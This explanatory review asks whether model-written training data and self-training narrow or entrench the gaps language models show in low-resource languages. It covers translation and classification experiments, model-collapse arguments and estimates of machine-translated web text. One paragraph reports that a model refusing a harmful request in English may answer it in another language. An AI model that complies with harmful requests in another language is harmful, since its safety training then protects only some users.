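# Whether synthetic data and self-training entrench or repair gaps in low-resource languages

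## What low-resource languages lack, and how model-written text enters training

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from enormous amounts of text, and few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have that much in digital form. For the others, developers increasingly make up the shortfall with synthetic data, which is training text that a model has written, translated or labelled. For Swahili, this can mean machine translations of English web pages, answers that a stronger model wrote, or sentences that the model in training produced.

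### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training, however many people speak it. *AI has a language problem*, from the think tank CEPA, gives Swahili and Burmese as examples, and both have many millions of speakers. Tagalog has about 80 million, but *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of more than 50 models in 30 languages, puts it in the lowest of three resource tiers because most of the Philippine internet is in English. The World Bank's August 2026 post *How well does AI speak your language?* reports that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses.

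Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is a source for many training sets. Burkert and colleagues estimate that English makes up 41% of it and German 6%. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, make up about 0.0001% each.

The text that exists in low-resource languages tends to be lopsided. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta built a translation system for 1,600 languages, reports that large multilingual collections lean toward formal and religious writing and contain little dialect or colloquial speech. A larger collection may therefore contain no more everyday language.

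Researchers also define "low-resource" differently. Thai is high-resource in one of the studies below, lower-resource in another, and in between for Burkert and colleagues, so two papers' averages for "low-resource languages" seldom cover the same languages.

### The four parts of the gap

Language models handle low-resource languages less well than English in four respects: task performance, fluency, range of variation and aligned behaviour. A method that narrows one of these gaps may widen another.

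Task performance is whether a model completes a task, such as solving a problem or preserving a sentence's meaning in translation. Researchers measure it by setting the same test in many languages. In *DeepSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (October 2026) did this for 12 Southeast Asian languages, eight of them low-resource, using professional human translations. The table gives some of their results. The mathematics column shows the percentage of correct answers, and the reading column shows how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 100.

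| Model | Mathematics: English | Mathematics: low-resource | Reading: English | Reading: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.0 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6 | 38.8 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

Google's commercial Gemini model loses under three points in mathematics, while the small open model, Llama, loses more than half its score. Open models also trail proprietary ones on other tasks. On medical questions in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the proprietary models in *HealMed* (2026) averaged between 79% and 84%, while no open or medically specialised model scored above 60%. Agents that carry out tasks on websites also do worse outside English, and the open models in *LoWAgent* (2026) again dropped the most.

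High scores on translated tests can overstate a model's command of a language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared three open models, each with and without extended reasoning. Scores on a translated mathematics test correlated strongly with scores on an English one (0.94), but hardly at all with users' ratings of the models' answers in other languages (−0.09). A model that gets better at mathematics can score higher on such a test without having learned any more Khmer. Averages can also hide gaps between languages. Claude Fable 5.1 scored an average of 94.0% on a general-knowledge test in 42 languages, from French to Yoruba, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how far Yoruba trails French.

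Round-trip translation depends more on how well a model knows the language itself. A model translates an English sentence into the target language and back, and judges compare the two English versions. Burkert and colleagues used three models as judges and scaled the results from 0 to 1. On the harder half of their sentences, the average across models was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian, and a language's score closely followed its share of Common Crawl. Maltese is an exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares. They attribute this to the carefully translated documents and steady funding that come with being an official EU language.

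The gap is closing on the same measurements. Between the models of mid-2024 and those of mid-2026, the average for the lowest tier rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for the top tier rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on the lowest tier. The top tier gained less partly because German and French have little room left to improve, but the lowest tier's gain is large in its own right. One weakness of the method is that the same model translates in both directions, so an error in the second translation can cancel one in the first.

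Where human reference translations exist, researchers often compare machine translations with them using chrF++, which scores the overlap in short character sequences, single words and word pairs from 0 to 100. The score rewards similar wording, so it penalizes a correct translation that uses different words and can give a wrong one credit for having mostly the right letters. Alastruey and colleagues therefore warn that chrF++ does not capture meaning.

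Reading and writing a language are separate skills, and the gap differs in size between them. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) tested reading by asking five models questions in English about news-length articles, changing only the language of the article. When the article was in one of 16 other languages, scores fell by an average of 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 17%. They fell by 0.061 in Portuguese, which has plenty of text, so most of the loss in reading comes simply from the article not being in English.

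Models seem much worse at writing low-resource languages than at understanding them. When Alastruey and colleagues used the Bible to test translation from English into 1,560 languages, they found that many existing models could understand poorly supported languages but could not produce anything resembling them. This is a problem for synthetic data, because generating it requires writing in the language.

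Fluency is whether text reads as though a competent native speaker wrote it. The most direct way to measure it is to ask native speakers to rate passages or choose between two, though cheaper studies use another model as the rater. Accurate text can still lack fluency. Swahili verbs carry their subject in a prefix, so *anasoma* by itself means "he or she is reading". A translator who follows the English word for word may write *yeye anasoma*, adding a separate pronoun that Swahili speakers normally use only for emphasis. Linguists use the term translationese for features like this that distinguish translated text from text first written in the language. A cruder failure is off-target output, where the model replies in the wrong language or variety.

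A model that writes fluently can also fail to recognise bad writing. Burkert and colleagues had linguists write sentences that test grammar rules English lacks, picked the ones that were hardest for models, and asked each model whether the sentence was grammatical. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. The models they retested on ordinary errors scored between 0.68 and 0.94, so the weakness is in detecting subtle mistakes. When models were wrong, they more often accepted a bad sentence than rejected a good one.

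Range of variation is how much of a language appears in a model's output. It includes varieties (dialects, regional forms and written standards) and the tail, which is the rare words, constructions and varieties at the low-probability end of a language's distribution. Researchers measure it by counting the distinct words and constructions in a large sample of output and comparing them with human text, or by asking a model for a particular dialect and checking whether it produces it. Broad multilingual tests are poorly suited to this. Burkert and colleagues, for instance, included only languages with one widely accepted standard, so that their linguists could agree on what counts as an error. This excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two scripts. Their scores measure how well models handle a standard language and indicate little about what happens to its dialects.

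A model's behaviour is aligned when it acts as its developers intend, following instructions, answering truthfully and refusing dangerous requests. Testers send the same harmful and harmless requests in each language and count the refusals, or ask people which of two answers is better. CEPA points out that a model that refuses a request for shoplifting tips in English may well answer it in another language. Safety training outside English is rare and covers a handful of high-resource languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry body's brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 languages, so this part of the gap is unmeasured for nearly all low-resource languages.

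### The stages of training

Developers build a model in stages, and synthetic text can enter at every one of them.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. It gains most of its knowledge of a language at this stage. Developers who lack text in a language can machine-translate English pages into it or have a model write articles and stories from scratch. They often use this text in continued pretraining, which is further next-word training of an existing model on new text. Alastruey and colleagues added machine-made sentence pairs during continued pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.

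A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model on example requests paired with good answers. Human-written examples in Khmer or Yoruba are scarce and expensive, so developers translate English collections or use a stronger model to write both the requests and the answers.

Preference training then teaches the model which of several acceptable answers people prefer. It uses preference data, meaning pairs of answers with the better one labelled. A model may write the answers, translate an English pair, or label the better answer.

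In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to a set of requests, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a simple program that checks a sum, or a reward model, a model trained to score answers in place of a human judge. Because the model generates all the answers at this stage, people can influence the wording only through the requests, the scorer and the model's earlier training.

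Companies disclose little about the proportion of synthetic data in their training sets. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material for Claude Fable 5.1, alongside public web pages and other datasets. Its description does not break down the synthetic data by language or training stage.

### Four ways of using model-written text

A short Swahili sentence is enough to show the main methods: *Mtoto anasoma kitabu kipya*, "The child is reading a new book."

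Back-translation starts with Swahili written by a person. A model translates it into English, and the model being trained learns to produce the original Swahili from that English. In forward translation, a model translates human-written English into Swahili, and the machine-written Swahili becomes the text that the model being trained learns to produce.

Self-training means training a model on its own outputs. Some papers call this self-distillation. For example, a model might write Swahili sentences and then train on them. Developers usually keep only the better outputs for training. Plain distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher.

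| Method | Human text | Model's text | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | The Swahili sentence | Its English translation | Human Swahili |
| Forward translation | The English sentence | Its Swahili translation | Machine Swahili |
| Self-training | At most the request | The model's own Swahili sentence | Its own Swahili |
| Distillation | At most the request | The teacher's Swahili sentence | The teacher's Swahili |

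The methods overlap. Forward translation is a kind of self-training if the model trains on its own translations, and a kind of distillation if the translations come from a different model.

In practice, these methods differ in where a mistake ends up. Swahili adjectives agree with the class of their noun, so a new book is *kitabu kipya*, and *kitabu mpya* is wrong in standard Swahili. If a model tends to write *kitabu mpya*, forward translation and self-training put the error in the target text, and training reinforces it unless a filter removes the sentence first. Distillation passes on the teacher model's errors, though a good teacher may write *kipya* and so correct the student. With back-translation, the machine's mistakes are in the English input, and the model is still trained to produce *kipya*. But back-translation needs Swahili text written by people, and low-resource languages lack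 human-written text.

Model-written text also ends up online and in later training sets, which could lead to model collapse, the loss of quality or diversity when models train on the output of earlier models. But a developer working on Khmer or Fijian may have no other way to get enough text. Does training on model-written text narrow the gap in task performance, fluency, range of variation and aligned behaviour, or entrench it?

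## The case that synthetic data repairs the gap

Researchers who build tools for low-resource languages argue for synthetic data on practical grounds. A translation tool for Somali or a search engine for Hausa needs training examples, but few exist, and paying people to write more is slow and costs more than most projects can raise. Large models already read many of these languages better than they write them. Developers can use that reading ability to produce training data now, and a flawed tool is more useful to a Somali speaker than no tool at all.

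### The cost of human data and the lack of an alternative

The price difference is easiest to see in speech. A usable speech recogniser needs several hundred hours of recordings, and *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) estimates that collecting them costs more than $100 to $150 an hour, even in the best case. At that rate, 300 hours in one language would cost at least $30,000. Synthetic recordings cost less than 1% as much.

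Synthetic text is even cheaper. In *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025) spent about $5,000 on OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce 15.7 million translated sentence pairs in seven languages, or roughly 3,000 pairs per dollar. The same reasoning is behind the machine-made sentence pairs in Meta's 1,600-language system and the machine translation of whole pretraining collections.

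Although synthetic text usually turns out worse than human text when researchers compare the two, supporters argue that for most languages it only has to improve a model, not match human writing. Basoz, Horne and Opper (2026) write in *Bootstrapping Embeddings for Low Resource Languages* that "alternatives often simply do not exist" to the data they generated. De Gibert and colleagues put it more bluntly: "When the alternative is no data at all, quantity is better than quality."

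Synthetic data often meets that low standard. But a developer with no training data in Hausa has other options, such as training on human-written English and hoping the skill carries over, putting a grammar book in the prompt, or paying for a few hundred human-written sentences. Experiments that compare synthetic data with one of these options are the strongest tests of the argument.

### Making data from what models can read

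Language models can be much better at translating from a low-resource language than into it. One example is Romansh, a Swiss minority language with 40,000 to 60,000 speakers and six written varieties. In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) scored translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many word sequences match a human translation. GPT-4o scored 48.3 from Romansh into German and 22.7 from German into Romansh. BLEU scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, but all four models they tried showed the same large difference.

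Basoz and colleagues built a method around this for training embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Search engines use these models to match questions to documents. Each training example contains three sentences: one sentence, a second that follows from it, and a third that contradicts the first. Such examples are plentiful in English but absent in most other languages.

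Their best method takes a real sentence in the target language from a web collection and has a model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, write the other two in English. Gemma therefore has to understand Hausa but not write it. They first trained Gemma for this task on 10,000 examples in 14 languages, of which Hindi was the only one they also tested.

The study compared the result with an embedding model trained on human-written English examples, a realistic alternative for a language with no data of its own. The scores below show how well each model's similarity ratings agreed with people's, with 100 as perfect agreement. They come from mmBERT, one of the study's two base models.

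| Training data | Hausa | Telugu | Korean | Average of 7 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written English | 29.4 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 66.8 |
| Synthetic, written in the target language by prompting | 45.2 | 76.6 | 68.0 | 66.4 |
| Synthetic, written in English | 56.1 | 83.5 | 72.6 | 72.3 |

The Hausa score nearly doubled, while the score for Korean, which the base model already handled well, was higher with the English data. With the other base model, the average gain was smaller, from 70.4 to 72.3. Simply prompting Gemma to write in the target language did no better on average than using English, and the Turkish it produced contained stray German, Russian and Chinese words. The successful method also depended on human translations. When Basoz and colleagues replaced those in Gemma's own training with machine translations, its output quality dropped badly.

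### Translating the European Parliament into seven languages

de Gibert and colleagues took the opposite approach and had the model write the low-resource language. They started from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and had GPT-4o translate the English version into Basque, Scottish Gaelic, Icelandic, Georgian, Macedonian, Somali and Ukrainian. This is forward translation. After they removed sentences in the wrong language, about 0.45% of the total, each language had between 2 and 2.4 million sentence pairs. Europarl already links its English sentences to versions in other EU languages, so the team could match the seven new languages with all 21 existing ones. That gave them 147 more language pairs without any further translation.

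Native speakers of five of the languages rated 100 sentences each from 0 to 100. In Macedonian and Ukrainian, more than 92% of the sentences scored 80 or higher. Only about 40% of the Basque and Icelandic sentences scored 60 or higher, and about 40% of the Georgian ones scored below 40, a score the researchers class as unacceptable. They found no raters for Somali or Scottish Gaelic, two of the three languages with the lowest automatic scores.

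They then trained existing translation systems on this data. The table shows the effect on two of them, Meta's NLLB and the open-source OPUS-MT, when translating from English. The metric is chrF, a version of chrF++ that compares only characters.

| Language | NLLB before | Change | OPUS-MT before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Gaelic | 49.94 | +1.87 | 41.60 | +10.47 |
| Georgian | 48.31 | +4.44 | 42.69 | +7.47 |
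| Somali | 45.90 | +0.24 | 44.20 | +2.15 |
| Icelandic | 47.98 | +4.95 | 51.97 | +1.83 |
| Basque | 52.05 | +4.27 | 54.99 | +0.69 |
| Macedonian | 60.13 | +2.19 | 64.45 | −2.46 |
| Ukrainian | 54.44 | +2.69 | 60.14 | −3.16 |

de Gibert and colleagues conclude that the fewer resources a language has, the more noise its training data can contain and still help. The OPUS-MT results fit this. Georgian gained over seven points from data that a native speaker rated poorly, while Macedonian and Ukrainian got worse despite having the cleanest data. The NLLB results fit less well, since Icelandic gained most and Somali's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

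Stronger evidence is that a small model trained from scratch on only the synthetic text beat the original NLLB, which is more than 20 times larger, in Basque, Scottish Gaelic, Icelandic and Georgian. Training on the extra language pairs also raised OPUS-MT's scores by 14.78 points from Finnish into Somali and by 21.64 from Somali into Finnish, although its initial scores were very low.

For three languages, the team also had translations collected from the web. Models trained on the web data scored higher than models trained on the synthetic data, by 0.7 points in Icelandic, 1.6 in Basque and 4.4 in Macedonian. The Basque web data gave the better score even though it was smaller, with about 1.5 million sentence pairs compared with 2.1 million synthetic ones. Its wider range of subjects may have helped, because the test used encyclopedic text and the synthetic data was all parliamentary speech.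 Combining the two sources gave the best score in all three languages, so the synthetic data helped even where web data was available.

The same method did not work for Romansh overall. Vamvas and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate German Europarl text into the six Romansh varieties, then added the result to a small set of human translations. The average score into Romansh fell from 29.2 BLEU with the human translations alone to 26.8 with the synthetic data added. Three varieties improved, but Sutsilvan, the smallest, dropped from 29.2 to 12.4 because Gemini often wrote a different variety from the one requested.

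### Small classifiers that match large models

Many useful tools only sort text, for instance by deciding whether a message is a complaint or which topic an article covers. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) tested synthetic data for this purpose in 11 languages. Four open models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Gemma 3, wrote 100 examples for each label. The researchers trained one copy of XLM-R, a small multilingual model, on these examples and another on the same number of human ones. The three tasks were recognising what a user wants from a voice assistant, identifying a sentence's topic, and telling positive from negative opinions.

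The table gives average F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 100.

| Task | Human data | Best synthetic data | Synthetic data from a label description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 92.8 | 87.7 | 82.5 |
| Topic | 84.0 | 74.1 | 69.6 |
| Opinion | 78.3 | 71.6 | 64.4 |

Synthetic data came within about five points of human data on one task and within seven to ten on the others. The prompt accounted for much of the difference. The best prompts included ten human-written examples per label in the target language, and the model then reviewed its own output and discarded bad examples. Replacing these examples with English ones lowered scores by almost six points on opinions but less than half a point on topics, perhaps because the topic test was translated from English.

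Results varied widely around the averages. With target-language examples and self-review, synthetic data trailed human data by 11.5 points in Welsh, while the smallest gap in German was 3.1 points. The smallest Gemma model rejected 65% of the Welsh topic sentences it had just written.

In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) asked whether small models could match the large model that wrote their training data. They used the same languages and the same three tasks, with Llama 3 70B as the generator. In low- and medium-resource languages, the small models needed only about 20 synthetic examples on average to match Llama. With all the synthetic examples, they beat Llama in low-resource languages by an average of 13 to 18 points, depending on how they used the examples.

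A student model trained only on Llama's output can outperform Llama, partly because Llama had more help generating data than classifying it. For generation, Llama was given ten human examples per label and filtered its own output, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. For classification, it had no examples and had to infer where one label ended and the next began. Generation is also easier because a model asked to write a Telugu request to set an alarm can choose wording it knows, while a classifier has to handle whatever a user says. The student then has only one narrow task to learn.

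The results by task support this explanation. On users' requests, where the ten labels need explaining, small models outscored Llama by up to 40 points in low-resource languages. On opinions, where "positive" and "negative" need no explanation, XLM-R never overtook Llama in low-resource languages and came close only after training on all 400 synthetic examples. Some of the small models' advantage therefore comes from the ten human examples, and the comparison would have been fairer if Llama had been given the same examples when it classified.

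The benefit also runs out quickly. Pecher and colleagues found that synthetic and human examples were about equally useful up to around 100 examples. By 400, the human ones led by as much as 10 points in low- and medium-resource languages. Anikina and colleagues found that synthetic data leveled off in Welsh and Azerbaijani at 50 to 60 examples per label, while human data generally kept helping. The two studies share test sets and some researchers, so they are not fully independent evidence. Still, both suggest that synthetic data is a cheap way to get a working tool for someone starting with ten examples per label.

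### Which languages and which gaps the experiments cover

Most of these languages are not among the worst served. Anikina and Pecher count Romanian and Slovenian, both official EU languages, as low-resource. The seven languages in the embedding study include Korean, Hindi and Indonesian. de Gibert and colleagues chose theirs partly because GPT-4o translated into them reasonably well in a pilot. They leave open how well a model must handle a language before the method works.

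*A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) covers languages with much less data: Kalamang from Indonesia, Mandan from North America and Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect. The researchers had fewer than 1,000 real sentence pairs for each, all taken from grammar books. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to make new pairs by swapping words in the real sentences and applying the books' grammar rules. For each language, they trained 32 versions of a translator into English, using different mixes of this data.

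Compared with training on the real pairs alone, the average chrF++ score rose from 12.7 to 14.7 in Kalamang but fell from 26.4 to 25.4 in Tuatschin and from 13.1 to 10.4 in Mandan. The best version for each language gained between 3.3 and 8.8 points, but choosing the best of 32 after seeing the test scores overstates the method's benefit. In Kalamang, putting sections of the grammar book in the prompt scored 27.8 without any training, compared with 21.5 for the best trained version.

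All these studies used generators from 2024 and 2025. Newer models translate poorly supported languages considerably better, so the same methods may now work for more of these languages.

Nearly all the evidence concerns task performance. A classifier produces labels and an embedding model produces numbers, so testing them doesn't show whether a model writes well. The native speakers who rated the Europarl translations gave a single score for meaning and fluency together, and they rated the training data rather than the trained systems' output. None of the studies tested aligned behaviour.

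In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) measured fluency and variety. They note that Wikipedia and Common Crawl contain text in only about 4% of the world's languages, while dictionaries and word lists cover about 70%. They gave three commercial models 300 dictionary words and three human-written examples with each request. Native speakers rated the fluency of five-word sentences in Hitu, a language of Indonesia, at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 for a request without these aids. In Acehnese, the rating rose from 3.1 to 4.3.

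The range of words and phrases also grew sharply, partly because each request supplied new dictionary words and the measure counted only words in the dictionary. In Vietnamese, which the models already wrote well, the dictionary made paragraphs less natural because it contained uncommon words and lacked everyday ones. Sinanta and colleagues have not yet trained a model on any of this text, so it is unknown whether doing so would improve a model's Hitu.

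## The case that synthetic data entrenches the gap

Most of the experiments that favour synthetic data train a model once and test it straight away. Critics are concerned with what happens later, when model-generated Hausa or Khmer text ends up on the web and new models train on it. Each new model may learn a narrower and less accurate version of the language than its speakers use. Task performance could then improve while fluency and range of variation decline.

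### Why small languages might lose first

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that model collapse will affect low-resource communities sooner than others and harm them more. Their position paper relies mostly on other people's findings. They use "low-resource" broadly, to include communities short of computing power or money as well as those short of text.

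The argument starts with the imbalance in a multilingual model's training data. English sentences are common and Albanian ones are rare, so Albanian as a whole lies in the tail of the distribution, as do dialects and minority viewpoints.

Training on model output erodes rare patterns first, because models underproduce them and overproduce common ones. Chance alone also removes some rare items. If a word turns up once in a million words on average, a million words of output will lack it more than a third of the time, and a model that trains only on that output cannot learn it. Jarvis and colleagues expect later models to handle frequent patterns well but retain less and less of everything else, rather than to produce gibberish.

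A small amount of human text is also easier for synthetic text to outweigh. Jarvis and colleagues reason that the amount of human text in a language depends on its speakers' wealth and internet access, whereas text is so cheap to generate that the amount of synthetic text may come to depend on the number of speakers. Suppose two languages have the same number of speakers, but one has 100 million human-written pages and the other 10 million. If each gains 10 million generated pages, synthetic text makes up 9% of the first language's pages and half of the second's. This unequal outcome is a forecast, and Jarvis and colleagues also describe a milder possibility in which every language ends up with the same synthetic share. Well-resourced languages might then suffer first, because synthetic data does more damage as datasets grow.

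The cost of human text makes the gap harder to close. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying fairly for a large model's training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Communities that can't afford human text turn to synthetic text, which may make additional data less useful. In one theoretical model they cite, reducing error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 10,000 examples if all are real, but 100,000 if a tenth are synthetic.

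Communities may even have a reason to generate text they know to be poor. If speakers of a language add nothing to the web while other languages grow, their language's share shrinks, so they may "poison their data merely to ensure their data remains salient". Jarvis and colleagues accept that this is probably better for a language than letting its share shrink further. Supporters of synthetic data similarly argue that the alternative is often nothing.

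Removing synthetic text afterwards could also do damage, because detection software may mistake unusual human writing for synthetic text. Jarvis and colleagues compare this with a well-known English training set whose makers discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", including pages in which minorities had reclaimed those words.

### The evidence for unequal erosion

Jarvis and colleagues report one experiment of their own, which they call preliminary. They used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of sentences in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Indonesian and Albanian had higher perplexity than English and French, which fits the idea that they lie in the tail. When the researchers added generated sentences to each language's set, perplexity fell in every language and the languages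 began to overlap. They read this as a sign that the languages were losing their differences.

The result only weakly supports the argument. Swedish and Polish were the worst affected, according to the caption, but both have far more digital text than Albanian, so the damage did not track the amount of text available. The reported sample sizes are also inconsistent, with 15,000 original and 5,000 generated sentences per language in the caption but 16,000 and 2,000 in the main text.

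Using GPT-2 is also a problem because OpenAI trained it almost entirely on English, so it predicts most other languages poorly, whether or not they are well resourced. And since generated text tends to have low perplexity under language models, adding it would lower a language's perplexity even if no model had lost anything it had learned.

Jarvis and colleagues also accept that prompts that set the language could limit collapse, which narrows the first part of their argument. A model left to write in any language would rarely produce Albanian, and Albanian would disappear from its output. But users normally tell a model which language to write in, or show it by writing in that language themselves. When they want Albanian, the model draws on what it learned from Albanian text, and English can't crowd Albanian out in the same way. Jarvis and colleagues warn, though, that the wording of prompts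 can introduce biases of its own, and they say it is an open question how collapse affects a multilingual model that generates text in a single small language.

Jarvis and colleagues discuss other objections too. Some studies find that models stabilise after several generations, and the most dramatic failures come from small datasets. Others have criticised research on collapse for switching between definitions. Jarvis and colleagues admit to doing this themselves, using one definition for the rising cost of data and another for the loss of rare forms. They also cite an estimate that it might take trillions of models for collapse to become noticeable, but reply that this assumes plentiful human text, which many languages don't have. The reply is reasonable, but they acknowledge that most experiments on collapse have used theoretical models, tightly controlled data or well-resourced languages,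 so the claim that small languages will be affected first is still largely a prediction.

### Losses within a language

A model told to write in Albanian will do so, but it may leave out rare Albanian words, verb forms and dialects. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) addresses this kind of loss, which could affect a thriving language as well as an endangered one.

Languages lose words all the time, so she has to explain why losing them to a model would be different. When people drop a word, they usually have another that does the same job. They replaced "roentgenogram" with "X-ray", which is shorter and means the same thing. People also keep inventing words, and one study of digitised books that she cites estimated that English was growing by about 8,500 words a year. Children simplify a language as they learn it, but speakers' need to make themselves understood keeps it expressive.

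A model is under no such pressure. It favours statistically likely forms, so a rare form can disappear even when no other form serves the same function. Her example is the French feminine plural *présidentes*, which disappeared in her own experiments with translation systems. She also cites experiments in which people and language models each developed small artificial languages. The models' languages were less varied than the people's, but the difference shrank when people and models worked together.

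Technology has changed languages before. Printing standardised spelling and raised some dialects above others, and spell-checkers still push writers toward approved forms. These tools spread or corrected what people had written, but a language model writes the text itself and may later train on it. Vanmassenhove thinks this makes the current change more disruptive.

This loss of variety may also be hard to see. Researchers often compare one text by a model with one text by a person, and the model's text can come out ahead because the model has learned from the vocabulary of millions of writers. The loss would only show up across thousands of texts, where models tend to repeat themselves more than people do. Standard translation scores such as BLEU would also miss it, since they rate individual translations.

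Vanmassenhove calls her paper a critique of the current direction of AI, says that her choice of literature reflects her own training, and notes that an engineer might see a flatter language as a more efficient one. Her examples come mainly from English and French, and she writes that "we can furthermore assume" that languages with little text or complex word forms would suffer more. This is plausible because speakers of languages such as Swahili and Turkish build long words out of many parts, so a large share of correct word forms are rare. Jarvis and colleagues list the effect of collapse on such languages among the questions that researchers still have to study.

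### How much of the web is machine-made

Both arguments depend on later models being trained on large amounts of machine-made text. For the smaller languages, the best-known evidence that they are comes from web text older than ChatGPT. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for sentences that appear in many languages at once, rather than trying to recognise machine translation from its style.

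The researchers started with a large collection of sentence pairs that others had matched automatically in web pages from December 2017 to February 2020. They then merged pairs that shared a sentence. If one pair links English "hello" to Spanish "hola" and another links it to Portuguese "olá", the three words form a group. This produced 2.2 billion groups, with 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. The researchers then used a program to estimate the quality of the translations and compared small groups with large ones.

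| Languages in the group | Share of all sentences | Average translation quality | Length of English sentences (characters) | English sentences classed as conversation or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% |

The more languages a sentence appears in, the worse its translations are, which suggests that machines produced them. In the ten languages with the least data, the average sentence appeared in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues conclude that most translated text in low-resource languages is machine-made.

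The content was poor even before translation. When the researchers searched the web for a sample of the short opinion sentences, most came from low-effort English articles on topics such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. They suspect that site owners translate these articles into dozens of languages to earn advertising money. A model that learns a small language from such pages picks up translation errors and sees a very narrow range of subjects.

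Some steps in this reasoning are firmer than others. The 57.1% in the table is the share of translated sentences, not of all web text, that belong to groups of three or more languages. The quality scores come from English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, so the conclusion about smaller languages assumes that the same pattern holds there. Thompson and colleagues also say that a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages is machine-made, but they could calculate how much of a language's text has a translation for only the 54 largest of their 90 languages. The software that matched the sentences is also more likely to match machine translations than human ones, which probably inflates the numbers. Languages that no translation system supported at the time would have had little of this text.

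*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate, with a different result. It is based on running AI-text detectors on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages dated from January 2019 to August 2026 and correcting for the detectors' known errors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The figure was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The difference has widened since January 2025, with the English share growing by 10.8 percentage points a year and the non-English share by 4.8.

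The non-English figure is only weak evidence against the forecast that synthetic text would take over smaller languages sooner. It combines every language except English, and languages like German and Japanese have so many pages that it barely reflects Khmer. Detection is also less reliable outside English. One of the two detectors caught only about 15% of AI text in other languages, so Visokay and colleagues used it only on English pages.

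The study also largely leaves out the older machine translations that Thompson and colleagues found. To estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing, Visokay and colleagues assumed that pages from before 2022 contained very little AI text. If a detector flagged a machine-translated page from 2019, their method would tend to count it as a false alarm. The two studies therefore measure different things, and a language could have few pages written by ChatGPT but many produced by older translation software.

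Figures for individual small languages are scarce, but *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which describes a Yiddish language model, includes an audit of the Yiddish section of mC4, a widely used multilingual training set drawn from Common Crawl. At least 29.8% of the documents appear to be machine translations, and another 21.9% are in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. A developer who used this section as Yiddish training data would therefore be training on documents more than half of which appear to be machine-translated or in the wrong language.

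Machine-translated text is difficult to filter automatically in a small language. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) tests detectors on English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans, but the Swahili and Afrikaans machine translations all come from the four systems used in training. Those tests can't show whether a detector would recognise Swahili translated by an unfamiliar system, as it would have to on the open web.

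### Wikipedia editions with too few editors

Bad Wikipedia articles may do more damage than bad pages elsewhere. Developers often repeat Wikipedia several times in a training set because they consider it high quality, and for some languages it is one of the few public sources of text. They also use it to train programs that sort web pages by language, so a faulty edition can affect which web pages a model is trained on as examples of that language.

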